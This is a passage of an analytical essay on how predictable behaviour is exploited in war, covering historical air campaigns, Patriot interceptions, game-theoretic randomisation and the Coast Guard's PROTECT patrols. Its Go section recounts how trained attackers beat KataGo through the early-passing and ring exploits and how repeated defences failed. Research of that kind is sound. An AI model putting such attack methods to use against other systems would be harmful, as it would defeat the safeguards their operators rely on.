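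The Americans lost 11 bombers in 324 sorties on the first four nights, or 3.4%. On the three later nights over Hanoi they lost 4 in 240, or 1.7%. The loss rate fell even though the North Vietnamese had used a Christmas truce to improve their defences before the second group of raids, which fits the view that predictability was killing crews. But with so few losses, chance could explain the difference. The Americans had also changed several things at once, and from 27 December they bombed the missile sites as well. On the second night, 93 bombers repeated the first night's routes and timings and all of them came back, which is hard for any simple account to explain.

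The museum gives about equal importance to the repeated routes, the turn, and the wind that blew away the metal strips escorting aircraft had dropped to confuse radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Linebacker II* adds that North Vietnam had secretly introduced a new fire-control radar that made its missiles more accurate. None of these accounts estimates how many bombers a less predictable plan would have saved.

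Even the totals are disputed. Air Force records show 15 bombers shot down, but the service told the press 17 and Congress 13. Drenkowski and Grau suspect the service left out aircraft that landed too damaged to fly again, and put the loss at 22 to 27. North Vietnam claimed 34. If the uncounted losses came mostly before or mostly after Christmas, the comparison above would change.

### Serbia in 1999 and the Bekaa Valley in 1982

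The F-117 was an American stealth aircraft, built to be very hard for radar to detect. On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a missile battery under Zoltan Dani shot one down near Belgrade. The National Interest blames mission planners for complacently scheduling the aircraft on routine flight patterns. It also reports that Dani tuned an old long-range radar to its lowest frequencies, which gave him a rough track of an F-117 within 15 miles. The track was too imprecise to guide a missile, so knowing where to look helped him a great deal.

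*When a Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk was downed*, an account on a hobby site, adds that luck played a part. Bad weather had grounded the jamming aircraft that usually escorted the F-117s, and a Serbian informant in Italy had reported this.

A Serbian officer gave a somewhat different explanation to a Japanese defence attaché, who recounts it in a commentary for NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute. The attaché had guessed that the Serbs worked out the flight path from earlier missions. The officer said they had learned from earlier engagements that their radar could pick up an F-117 while it was turning and releasing its bombs, and they fired two missiles at that moment. If he was right, a new route would have helped the pilot only by keeping him out of the battery's reach, because any F-117 on a bombing run would be exposed to radar in the same way.

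One aircraft is too few to show how much each cause contributed, but Dani's own conduct suggests that being hard to predict helps. His unit moved constantly and set out decoys, and NATO aircraft fired 23 radar-seeking missiles at it without destroying a battery.

Syria's missile crews in Lebanon did much worse in June 1982. An air-defence radar has to transmit in order to see, and its transmissions reveal where it is. When an unknown aircraft approaches, the crew can switch on and give away its position, or stay silent and risk being bombed. Switching on is usually the better choice, and Israel made use of that. In the months before its attack, according to Weapons and Warfare, Israel flew remotely piloted aircraft into the Bekaa Valley to set off the radars. It plotted the batteries and recorded their signals, which helped it to design jamming against them. (The same account dates the attack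 to October, so its details need some caution.)

On 9 June, Israel destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries within hours, according to *Mole Cricket 19*, a post on MiGFlug's company blog. The post also describes decoy drones luring the radars into switching on during the attack itself. *The Bekaa Valley*, a US Air Force case study (Clary, 1988), calls the operation one of the most lopsided in modern warfare.

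Israel knew where to aim because the radars responded predictably, but it still needed the jamming, the missiles and the coordination to destroy so many batteries in one afternoon. The Syrians had also ignored Soviet advice to move their batteries regularly and set up dummy ones, so the positions Israel plotted in spring were probably still accurate in June. Switching the radars on only at random times would have revealed less to Israel, but it would also have limited what the crews could detect.

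Israel's approach was also harder to learn from than a nightly ambush would have been. The reconnaissance flights did Syria no visible harm, so its crews had little reason to change their habits before Israel attacked.

### The Go program that lost to a bad player

Human crews can complain when their tactics become predictable, as the B-52 crews did. The best evidence of what happens when a machine is predictable comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human.

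Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing themselves, but this attacker played frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn from the games, and trained only on its own side of the games. It started against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves instead of assuming that KataGo would choose moves the way it did.

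The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired version. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until a move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well beyond the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good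 home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker had learned to exploit one weakness in one opponent, but it was otherwise a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring trick himself, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08%, from ring positions. The old attacker then won far less often, and in one test it lost all 50 games. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved program by using a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two new defences. In the first, an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat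 each other for nine rounds. The second was a Go program built on a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the old kind.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
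| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different kind of network | 78% | 65,536 |

Each defence worked against the attacks it was built for but failed against a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which a human novice can learn to avoid in general. One used a new tactic, inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rules then stopped it from taking stones back. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

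The defences did make attacks take more computing. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but nobody had managed it for Go.

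Newer experiments in other games support this. *Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reports that a trained attacker beat every program tested in a fighting game more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and throwing well-timed low kicks. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks (2026)* compared programs for a card game and found that some that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. That result comes from one training run per program, but it suggests that a military that ranks its drones by flying them against each other may miss large differences in how exploitable they are.

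The Go attackers could query a copy of the program they were attacking as often as they liked, which a navy may not be able to do. An enemy can sometimes obtain a copy, as the unencrypted minicomputer in Zaporizhzhia shows, but it can sometimes exploit predictable behaviour without one. *AlphaExploitem (2026)* describes a poker program that learns from an opponent's previous hands how to exploit its mistakes, while still playing competitively against opponents that make few. It did this in two very small versions of poker, mostly against deliberately flawed players. A radar crew with two hundred nights of tracks is in a similar position, but it faces many more possible situations and has far fewer examples to learn from.

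### One weakness, many drones

Suppose the coastal state owns 100 drones that all run the same software. The navy may have to use up several boats to discover that a silent boat brings a drone down to 200 metres, but it only has to discover this once. It can then send armed boats to meet many drones on the same night, before the commander has learned anything from the first loss. If the 100 drones ran 20 different sets of rules, the same tactic might work on only five of them.

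Identical drones also check each other's work poorly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains the mathematics for AI systems that write and test software. The chance that two systems both fail is the product of their separate failure rates plus the covariance of their failures, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases.

Suppose two drones inspect the same boat. Nine boats in ten are easy to identify, and each drone gets 1% of them wrong. The tenth is hard, and each drone gets it wrong half the time. Each drone therefore misidentifies 5.9% of boats overall (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%). If errors had nothing to do with the boat, both drones would be wrong about 0.35% of the time. Because both struggle with the same boats, they are both wrong about 2.5% of the time, even if their errors on any given boat are independent. If they are exact copies looking at the same image,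 they always make the same mistakes, so both are wrong 5.9% of the time.

An opponent makes this worse by sending only boats that each drone gets wrong half the time. Ten drones with independent errors would all be wrong about such a boat only about once in a thousand times, but ten exact copies with the same view would all be wrong half the time. Real drones see a boat from different angles, which would make them somewhat less likely to all be wrong together.

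Buying from two suppliers may help less than it seems to. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, and argues that AI products built on the same underlying model or data will share even more blind spots. The claim about AI is partly a hypothesis, and it concerns software security rather than weapons. Results from Go offer some support. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never played. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it would not normally be expected to win any games against strong programs. Human players then adapted the ring trick and beat both programs, along with several others. In *When Actions Disappear (2026)*, attacks that blocked a game-playing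 program's most useful moves also worked on other programs.

Human crews can also share a weakness, as the B-52s that all made the same turn showed. But a pilot who sees the aircraft ahead explode may try something else, whereas the hundredth drone will descend to 200 metres exactly as the first did unless its software takes the earlier loss into account. The commander can, however, fix all 100 drones with one update, which is faster than retraining a hundred crews. The Go results suggest that the update will stop the trick she knows about but not some similar ones.

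### Robot tanks and Russian missiles

RAND had human players fight with and against robotic vehicles in tabletop games, separate from the wargame about escalation. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes two games between American and Russian forces of about company size. One used remotely operated vehicles and the other used fully autonomous ones.

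Players found they could exploit the link between remotely operated vehicles and their human operators. Tarraf and colleagues concluded that these vehicles had "easily exploitable" disadvantages compared with both autonomous and crewed ones. Keller (2021), writing about the game in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, notes that destroying the crewed control vehicles effectively disabled the robots. Players also used robots as bait, exploiting the enemy's habit of shooting at what it sees. The main findings include no case of a player learning an autonomous vehicle's fixed rules and using them against it, but this is little evidence that the rules were safe from exploitation, because two games gave players little chance to learn them.

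A war gives opponents many more chances to observe how a system behaves. Ukraine uses the American Patriot system against Russian ballistic missiles, including the ground-launched Iskander-M and the air-launched Kinzhal. Patriot's software calculates where an interceptor will meet the incoming missile. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, explained in The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* that this point is harder to predict when the missile manoeuvres in flight. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russian multi-direction attacks and mixed tactics push Patriots to their operational limits*, he has also said that Patriot engages ballistic missiles automatically, which makes it harder to time a shot at one that manoeuvres.

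In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Russia had probably modified both missiles. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses* (2025), they now veer off their predictable path near the target, some in a steep dive. The Financial Times' figures, repeated in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025), show Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles falling from 37% in August to 6% in September, although Russia launched fewer of them.

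The figures that suggest changed behaviour was a sudden and complete success are less solid than they seem. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, counts 67 interceptions of 179 missiles from June to the end of September, which is also 37%. Both figures cannot be right for the same set of missiles, because a rate that peaked at 37% in August and then fell to 6% must average less than 37% over the four months.

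One good night can greatly change a monthly interception rate. In RUSI's data, six engagements also produced 52 of the summer's 67 interceptions, and Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of 50 attacks. Earlier in 2025, before the summer, it had stopped only about 15% of such missiles. From 1 to 24 October it stopped 14 of 78, or about 18%, so the autumn may have been partly a return to normal.

RUSI considers three explanations for the decline. Russia may be firing the missiles on a higher arc, so that they come down faster and can turn harder, since the force available for a turn grows with the square of speed. However, Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor has hit test targets that fly faster than an Iskander could, which suggests it should cope with sharp turns. Russia may instead have improved the decoys that the Iskander releases. This would better fit reports of a software upgrade, but RUSI found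 no firm evidence for it. RUSI thinks large coordinated salvos are an unlikely cause, since Ukraine has faced them from the start and may even do better against them.

Ukrainian officials are more certain. Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, a defence attaché, told Janes in November 2025 that changes to the missiles' trajectory had reduced interceptions, and that Patriot's manufacturers were working with Ukraine on a response. Janes also quotes an American inspector general who blamed "recent Russian tactical improvements" for Patriot's difficulties between April and June, before the supposed peak in August. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that the interception rate was back to nearly 40% by January 2026 and suggests that a delivery of new interceptors may have helped.

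The change in trajectory probably made the missiles harder to hit, since people who operate Patriot and people who supply it both treat the change as a real problem, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 37% to 6%. Patriot had been exploiting the missiles' predictable path, and Russia changed the behaviour its opponent was counting on, as the coastal state would have to do with its drone.

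### Knowing without being able to act

Throughout 1972, North Vietnam's fighters shot down American aircraft by day, about 90 of them according to Anatoliy Khyupenen, the Soviet general who advised its air defences. The B-52s always came at night, and Khyupenen said they kept their navigation lights on the whole way to hold formation. This made them very predictable targets, but the fighter pilots had no experience of fighting at night, and according to American records they shot down one B-52 at most.

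Ukraine has faced a similar problem on a larger scale. RUSI counts 345 attacks with Iskanders or Kinzhals between September 2022 and October 2025, and Ukraine intercepted no missiles in 273 of them. Some of those missiles must have flown just where a Patriot crew would have expected, but Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries, and most places were outside their range.

Time can protect a predictable system in the same way. Suppose the drone will be over the buoy from 9:20 to 9:40, and the navy's nearest armed boat needs an hour to get there after the navy sees the drone take off. A surprise visit is safe, but if the drone comes every evening, the boat can leave before takeoff. Software updates also delay an attacker, though perhaps not for long. After KataGo's first repair, the ring attacker needed about 1,155 days of work by a single graphics processor to recover, or about 28 hours if that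 work were spread evenly over 1,000 processors.

An opponent may also be able to predict behaviour before it has the means to exploit it. In the 1973 war, Arab surface-to-air missile (SAM) batteries made Israeli commanders doubt that fighters could still win control of the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* quotes David Ivry, who led the Israeli air force in 1982, on the lesson: "We have to find an answer to the SAM batteries." Finding one took Israel almost nine years. Syria began moving its batteries into the Bekaa Valley in April 1981, and Israel destroyed them fourteen months later.

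## How does randomising tactics work, and does it matter if the enemy knows the odds?

If the radar crew learns the drone's habits, the commander can change them, but the crew will then learn the new ones. Randomising the drone's tactics avoids this cycle, because once the crew knows the odds it has nothing more to learn. The commander can also pick odds that she would not mind the crew knowing.

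Suppose the coastal state is now at war and sends one drone each night to attack a fuel depot across the water. The drone can take a northern or a southern route. The opposing navy has a single missile boat, which can guard only one route, and the navy must choose before it knows which route the drone will take. Using invented numbers, suppose the drone gets through on the northern route 20% of the time if the boat is there and 90% if it isn't. On the southern route the figures are 40% and 80%.

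### Working out the odds

If the drone always flies south, the navy will notice and keep its boat there, so the drone will get through 40% of the time. Always flying north is worse, at 20%.

Suppose the commander sends the drone north with probability *p* and south with probability 1 − *p*. If the boat guards the north, the drone's chance of getting through is 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), or 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the boat guards the south, the chance is 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.5*p*. As *p* rises, the first chance falls and the second rises. A navy that knows *p* will guard the side that gives the drone the lower chance, so the commander does best where the two are equal. That happens when 1.1*p* = 0.4, so *p* is 4/11, or about 36%. The drone's chance of getting through is then about 0.58 whichever side the boat guards.

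| How the drone chooses | Gets through if the boat guards north | Gets through if the boat guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Always north | 20% | 90% |
| Always south | 80% | 40% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 65% |
| North with probability 4/11 | 58% | 58% |

A coin flip guarantees the drone a better chance of getting through than either fixed route, but it sends the drone north too often. A navy that knows about the coin will guard the north every night and hold the drone's success rate to 50%. With the 4/11 mix, the drone gets through 58% of the time whether the navy guards the north, guards the south, alternates or flips a coin of its own, so the commander loses nothing if the navy learns the odds.

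The navy can make the same calculation. If it guards the north with probability *q*, a drone flying north gets through with probability 0.9 − 0.7*q* and a drone flying south with probability 0.4 + 0.4*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 5/11, again at about 0.58. The navy could publish its odds too, and no choice of route would raise the drone's chance of getting through above 0.58.

So the commander can guarantee at least 58%, and the navy can guarantee that she gets no more. The two figures match because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In any two-player game with a finite number of moves where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss (a zero-sum game), the most that one player can guarantee with a mixed strategy equals the least to which the other can hold that player. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) calls this number the value of the game. *Where to Hide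 the Traps* (2026) notes that committing publicly to the best odds in a zero-sum game neither helps nor hurts.

The randomising drone gets through 58% of the time whatever the navy does, so it can't take advantage of the navy's mistakes. If the navy left its boat in the north every night, a drone that always flew south would get through 80% of the time, while the randomising drone would still get through only 58% of the time. A commander who spots such a habit will be tempted to exploit it, but the navy might be faking it as bait.

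### When publishing the odds helps

Few real conflicts are exactly zero-sum, since both sides usually want to avoid some outcomes, such as an accidental war. When they do, a state can gain by letting its opponent know the odds. Conitzer shows this with a small abstract game whose payoffs happen to fit the coastal state's peacetime patrols.

Each night the drone either patrols close to the boundary or stays well back, and the navy either sends warships to escort its fishing boats or keeps the warships in port. The state operating the drone gains 1 by patrolling close, whatever the navy does, and gains 2 if the warships stay in port. The navy wants its warships at sea when the drone is close and would rather save the fuel when it isn't.

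| | Navy sends warships | Navy keeps them in port |
|---|---|---|
| Drone patrols close | State 1, navy 1 | State 3, navy 0 |
| Drone stays back | State 0, navy 0 | State 2, navy 1 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the state will patrol close because that gets it 1 more whatever the navy does. The navy expects this and sends its warships, so the state gets 1. If the state can bind itself to stay back, the navy will keep its warships in port and the state will get 2. Conitzer points out that a promise alone would not work, because the state would gain by breaking it and the navy knows this.

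The state can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose it commits to patrolling close on a random 49% of nights. The navy averages 0.51 by staying in port and 0.49 by sending warships, so it stays in port. The state then averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2, or 2.49. It can get as close to 2.5 as it likes by raising the 49% closer to 50%.

This advantage is general. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, found that a player who commits first to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in simultaneous play, mainly because the player can always commit to the odds it would have used anyway.

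But the best commitment tends to be fragile. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that in almost all games with randomly chosen payoffs, if the best commitment is a mixed one, the opponent has another reply that is just as good for itself and worse for the side that committed. (Zero-sum games are an exception.) In the patrol game, if the state patrols close on exactly half of nights, the navy does equally well whether or not it sends warships. If it sent them, the state would average 0.5 instead of 2.5. Even at 49%, sending warships would lower the navy's average by only 0.02 a night, which a cautious admiral might well accept. A sensible state would patrol close on perhaps 40% of nights. Its own average would fall only slightly, to 2.4, and sending warships would then lower the navy's average by 0.2.

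### Publish the odds, hide the draw

These gains disappear if the navy also learns what the drone will do tonight. If the drone patrols close half the time, the navy would send warships on those nights, when the state gets 1, and keep them in port on the other nights, when the state gets 2. The state would then average 1.5, less than the 2 it gets by always staying back. Conitzer explains that when the opponent sees the result of the draw before acting, randomising can never beat the best fixed choice. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, reach the same conclusion for a defender who places sensors to catch intruders. Randomising can help that defender only if the intruder has to respond to the odds rather than the current layout.

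In the attack on the fuel depot, a navy that saw the route in time would always have its boat in the right place. The drone would then get through with probability 4/11 × 0.2 + 7/11 × 0.4, or about 33%, which is less than the 40% it would get by always flying south.

Occasional leaks do less harm. *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) studies cases where the opponent knows the odds and also gets unreliable information about the draw. In a simple version, the navy learns the route in advance on a fraction *e* of nights and knows only the odds on the rest. The drone's chance of getting through is then about 0.58 − 0.25*e*. With these numbers, that chance stays above 40%, and randomising is worthwhile, until the navy learns the route on about 71% of nights.

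Seeing the drone turn helps the navy only if the missile boat still has time to move, so the commander benefits if the two routes are the same for the first hour and split only near the end.

The commander also has to consider how separate draws are linked. Lin and colleagues give an example in which an intruder passes through two stages and can go left or right at each. On half of the nights, sensors cover both left-hand paths, and on the other half they cover both right-hand paths. An intruder who keeps to one side gets through half the time, while one who switches sides is always caught. If the defender made a separate draw at each stage, each path would still be covered half the time, but an intruder would get through only one time in four, whatever route they chose. Likewise, if one draw sets the route for a fleet of 100 drones, the first drone that the navy sees reveals the route of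 the other 99.

A military often won't know whether its opponent has watched closely enough to learn the odds. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, studied this problem for a defender who spreads guards over several targets while an attacker picks one. They found that if guards are free to skip any of their assigned targets, the best odds against an attacker who watches are also optimal when both sides choose at the same time. The defender can then use the same odds whether or not the attacker is watching.

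This can fail when guards cannot skip part of a schedule, as with air marshals who must fly out and back, but it very rarely failed in computer-generated games. It failed in a relatively large number of games when the attacker could hit several targets at once. That exception is more worrying for defence against drones, because they can arrive in groups.

### Random patrols in Boston

In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began using a program called PROTECT to randomise its patrol schedules in the Port of Boston. The boats have crews and the imagined opponent is a terrorist, so the evidence is about randomised schedules rather than autonomous weapons, but it is unusually detailed. Most of it comes from *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013), written by a team that included Coast Guard staff. Similar programs were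 already helping to place checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on international flights.

The Coast Guard doesn't have enough boats to watch every important site in the port all day. PROTECT groups nearby sites into patrol areas and lists the round trips from base that a boat can finish within a time limit. At each area the crew can do something quick or something slower and more thorough. (An earlier design planned trips between individual sites, but it needed travel times for hundreds of pairs and seemed to micromanage the crews.)

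The program then scores each patrol against each possible attack. Risk analysts estimated the value of each site from the deaths, injuries and economic damage an attack might cause. If stopping an attack is worth 150, failing to stop it is worth −50, and a patrol has a 50% chance of stopping it, the score is 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × (−50), or 50. The developers treated the game as zero-sum for simplicity, although they recognised that a terrorist might value even a failed attack for its publicity.

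Many patrols do the same things in a different order, so PROTECT merges these and drops any patrol that is plainly worse than another. An, Shieh and colleagues report in *PROTECT*, an earlier and shorter account of the system, that for patrols of up to 90 minutes this cut memory use from 540 to 20 megabytes and running time from 30 seconds to 11.

PROTECT uses a "quantal response" model, in which the attacker favours better targets but doesn't always pick the best one. The probability of attacking a target is proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power λ*G*, where *G* is the attacker's expected gain and λ measures how reliably the attacker chooses well. At λ = 0, every target is equally likely to be attacked. If one target offers a gain of 2 and another offers nothing, the attacker picks the better one 73% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 95% of the time at λ = 1.5. The developers thought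 λ for real attackers fell between 0.5 and 4, and chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result across that range.

The program calculates the best odds against this attacker, draws a patrol for each day and picks the starting hour at random. In one five-day sample, boats left at 3 pm, 3 am, 5 pm, 4 pm and 6 pm. An officer can accept the schedule or add constraints and run the program again. This is practical, but an officer who reruns the program until the schedule looks right is no longer using the odds it calculated.

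To test the model of the attacker, the developers had people play an online game with eight targets and three guards. Players saw the payoffs and the exact odds that each target had a guard, and they won or lost ten cents a point. The developers compared five ways of calculating the guards' odds in seven versions of the game, with 40 responses to each. In all seven, the quantal response method did better than the method that assumes a perfectly rational attacker, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

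This suggests that the minimax odds are not the best against ordinary people, who make mistakes that a defender can exploit. It does not show that randomising beats a fixed schedule, because all five methods randomised. The players were also not terrorists, and they could see the odds without having to watch a harbour for weeks.

Simulations based on Boston also favoured the quantal response odds. The developers shifted the probability of guarding each site by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, as might happen if crews were called away. Both methods did worse, but the quantal response odds now beat the perfect-rationality odds against every type of attacker tested. The perfect-rationality method leaves several sites equally attractive to attack, so an error is likely to expose at least one of them. Choosing patrols with equal odds, as if all sites mattered equally, worked well only against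 attackers who also chose roughly at random.

The Coast Guard also compared real patrols before and after it adopted PROTECT. The human-made schedules had a clear weekly pattern, with many patrols on one day and few on another, and the more valuable areas did not consistently get more visits. Under PROTECT, the quiet day disappeared and the valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. The comparison is not exact because the Coast Guard redrew the patrol areas in between.

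A Coast Guard team that plays attackers assessed the port before and after the change and judged that deterrence had improved, though An and colleagues give no figures. They also report that crews noted some illicit activity after the change, where none had been documented before, and that businesses in the port said the Coast Guard "seems to be everywhere, all the time", although the number of boats had not increased.

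None of this shows that PROTECT deterred or stopped an attack. The Coast Guard was judging its own patrols and had no similar port without PROTECT for comparison. The mock attackers had also given crews better guidance on how to patrol, which might by itself explain the extra reports. PROTECT both made patrols harder to predict and sent boats to the valuable areas more often, so a fixed schedule with the same emphasis might have produced some of the same benefits. Even so, the Coast Guard considered Boston a success and by 2013 was testing the system in New York.

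### Committing forces in the open

So far the state has published the odds but hidden the move it drew. Sometimes it can gain by revealing the move too. A standard way to study this is the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide limited forces among several battlefields. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, analyse a version in which each side wins a share of every battlefield in proportion to the forces it sends there. They compare a game in which both sides choose at once with one in which a leader commits to its allocation first and a follower sees it before choosing.

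In their example, the leader values the first battlefield at 1 and the second at 5. The follower values them at 1 and 0.5.

| Leader's forces | Leader's payoff, simultaneous | Leader's payoff, committing first | Follower's payoff, simultaneous | Follower's payoff, seeing the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the follower's | 2.16 | 2.46 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| Twice the follower's | 4.89 | 4.92 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

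The weaker leader gains by openly sending more forces to the battlefield it values less. The follower moves forces there in response, which weakens its defence of the battlefield the leader values more. The stronger leader instead concentrates further on the battlefield it values more. This leaves more of the other battlefield to the follower, who prefers it, so both sides gain.

In this model, the leader is never worse off for committing first, because it can always commit to the allocation it would have chosen in simultaneous play. But committing first makes no difference if the two sides value the battlefields in the same proportions, and it gains the leader little if its forces are far larger. Whether the follower gains or loses depends on the balance of forces.

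The result depends on the rule for sharing battlefields. Suppose instead that two sides with equal forces fight over three battlefields of equal value, and the larger force on each battlefield takes all of it. Whatever allocation the leader announces, the follower can abandon the battlefield where the leader is strongest and outnumber it on the other two. The leader then loses two out of three every time, whereas it could win half on average if it randomised and hid the draw. An attack that either gets through or fails is closer to this winner-take-all case. A state might therefore gain by showing how many drones it has based on each coast while hiding where it will send them on a given night.

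### Where randomising breaks down

The commander calculates her odds from estimates that may be wrong. Suppose she believes that the drone gets through a guarded southern route 40% of the time, but the navy has fitted its boat with a better radar and the true figure is 10%. She will still send the drone north with probability 4/11, expecting a 58% chance of success, but a navy that guards the south will reduce that chance to about 39%. She would now do better to choose the route by a coin flip, which guarantees a 50% chance. The navy probably knows its radar's performance better than she does.

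Mistakes can do more harm when the game is not zero-sum, because the state must also estimate what its opponent wants. Korzhyk and colleagues note that defenders generally don't know an attacker's payoffs exactly. In the patrol game, suppose that meeting a close patrol with warships is worth 2 to the navy instead of 1, perhaps because an admiral's career depends on it. If the state patrols close on 40% of nights, the navy now averages 0.8 by sending warships and 0.6 by staying in port, so it sends them. The state's average drops from 2.4 to 0.4, less than the 1 it would have had without commitment.

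Sometimes there is too little to randomise. If fog closes the northern route, the drone is back to 40%. Several routes may also pass through the same strait, where an ambush would catch the drone whichever route it took. PROTECT's patrols must all start and end at the base, so they visit that area most. The risk of collision similarly limited the B-52s' options over Hanoi.

People also find it hard to leave a random schedule alone. With the right odds, the drone has about a 26% chance of flying south on all three of any three consecutive nights. A commander who picks routes by feel may think three southern flights in a row look like a habit, and so always send the drone north after two. Once the navy notices, it can guard the north on those nights and hold the drone's chance of success to 20%.

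A PROTECT user similarly asked whether something was wrong when the program scheduled no patrols to start at 4 am or 4 pm in a 60-day test. If each of the 24 hours is equally likely, a given hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up in 60 draws, so about two hours should be expected to go unused. An and colleagues had to prepare a briefing on probability to answer such questions. The old weekly pattern in Boston might also show that people randomise badly, but staffing or habit could equally explain it, since there is no sign that the schedulers were trying to be random.

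A draw kept secret from the enemy may also surprise friendly forces. Gunners on the drone's own side may shoot it down if they don't know its route, and allied ships may plan around the wrong route. But each person who learns the draw could leak it. For security, PROTECT runs on computers with no network connection.

Hiding random choices from allies also weakens a defence. Suppose two allied boats protect three harbours. If each picks a harbour at random without telling the other, they end up in the same one a third of the time, and any given harbour is empty 44% of the time. If they share a single draw that always sends them to different harbours, any given harbour is empty 33% of the time. The allies then have to agree on each day's draw over a link that the enemy cannot read. An autonomous boat could instead carry a list of draws made in advance, but an enemy that captured the boat would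 also get the list.

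## What could a military declare about its systems without giving away its tactics?

A radar crew that knows the odds of each route still doesn't know whether the drone might fire on the boats it meets. The coastal state could address this by publishing a declared behaviour envelope, which limits what the drone will do but leaves its choices within those limits open. It might declare five kinds of limit for its patrol drone, and an opponent could use each of them.

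| Declared limit | What it reassures the other side about | What an opponent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Area: stays two kilometres back from the boundary | The drone will not attack across the line | Use the strip of water where the drone never goes |
| Targets: never attacks fishing boats | Fishing crews can work near the drone | Disguise armed boats as fishing boats |
| Warning: signals 60 seconds before firing | A boat that strays has time to turn back | Use the minute to shoot first or get away |
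| Response: does not fire because a ship approaches or tracks it by radar | Routine escorting and tracking will not start a fight | Come close enough to ram, jam or study the drone |
| Lost link: does not fire after losing contact with its commander | A fault will not leave an armed drone hunting alone | Jam the link to disarm the drone |

The state can announce only that a drone that has lost its link will not fire, which leaves the drone free to take any route back. Announcing that it flies straight home would reassure the crew only slightly more, and would let the navy jam the link and wait on the line between the drone and its base.

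The navy could discover some of these limits without an announcement. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, says an adversary may deliberately provoke an uncrewed system to see how it reacts, and calls the result "stimulative intelligence". A navy willing to point a radar at the drone a few times will learn how it responds, so the state gives away little by publishing that response. Publishing the length of the warning gives away more, because the navy cannot safely test it in peacetime.

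### Precedents from crewed ships and aircraft

Navies have long published limits in the form of zones. In April 1982, Britain declared an exclusion zone of 200 nautical miles around the Falkland Islands and said it would treat Argentine ships and aircraft inside as hostile. On 2 May, a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the zone, killing 323 people. Britain had separately warned that it might act against threatening ships elsewhere, but many people understood the zone as a promise not to attack beyond it. A state that declares where its drones may attack should therefore also say whether they might attack elsewhere.

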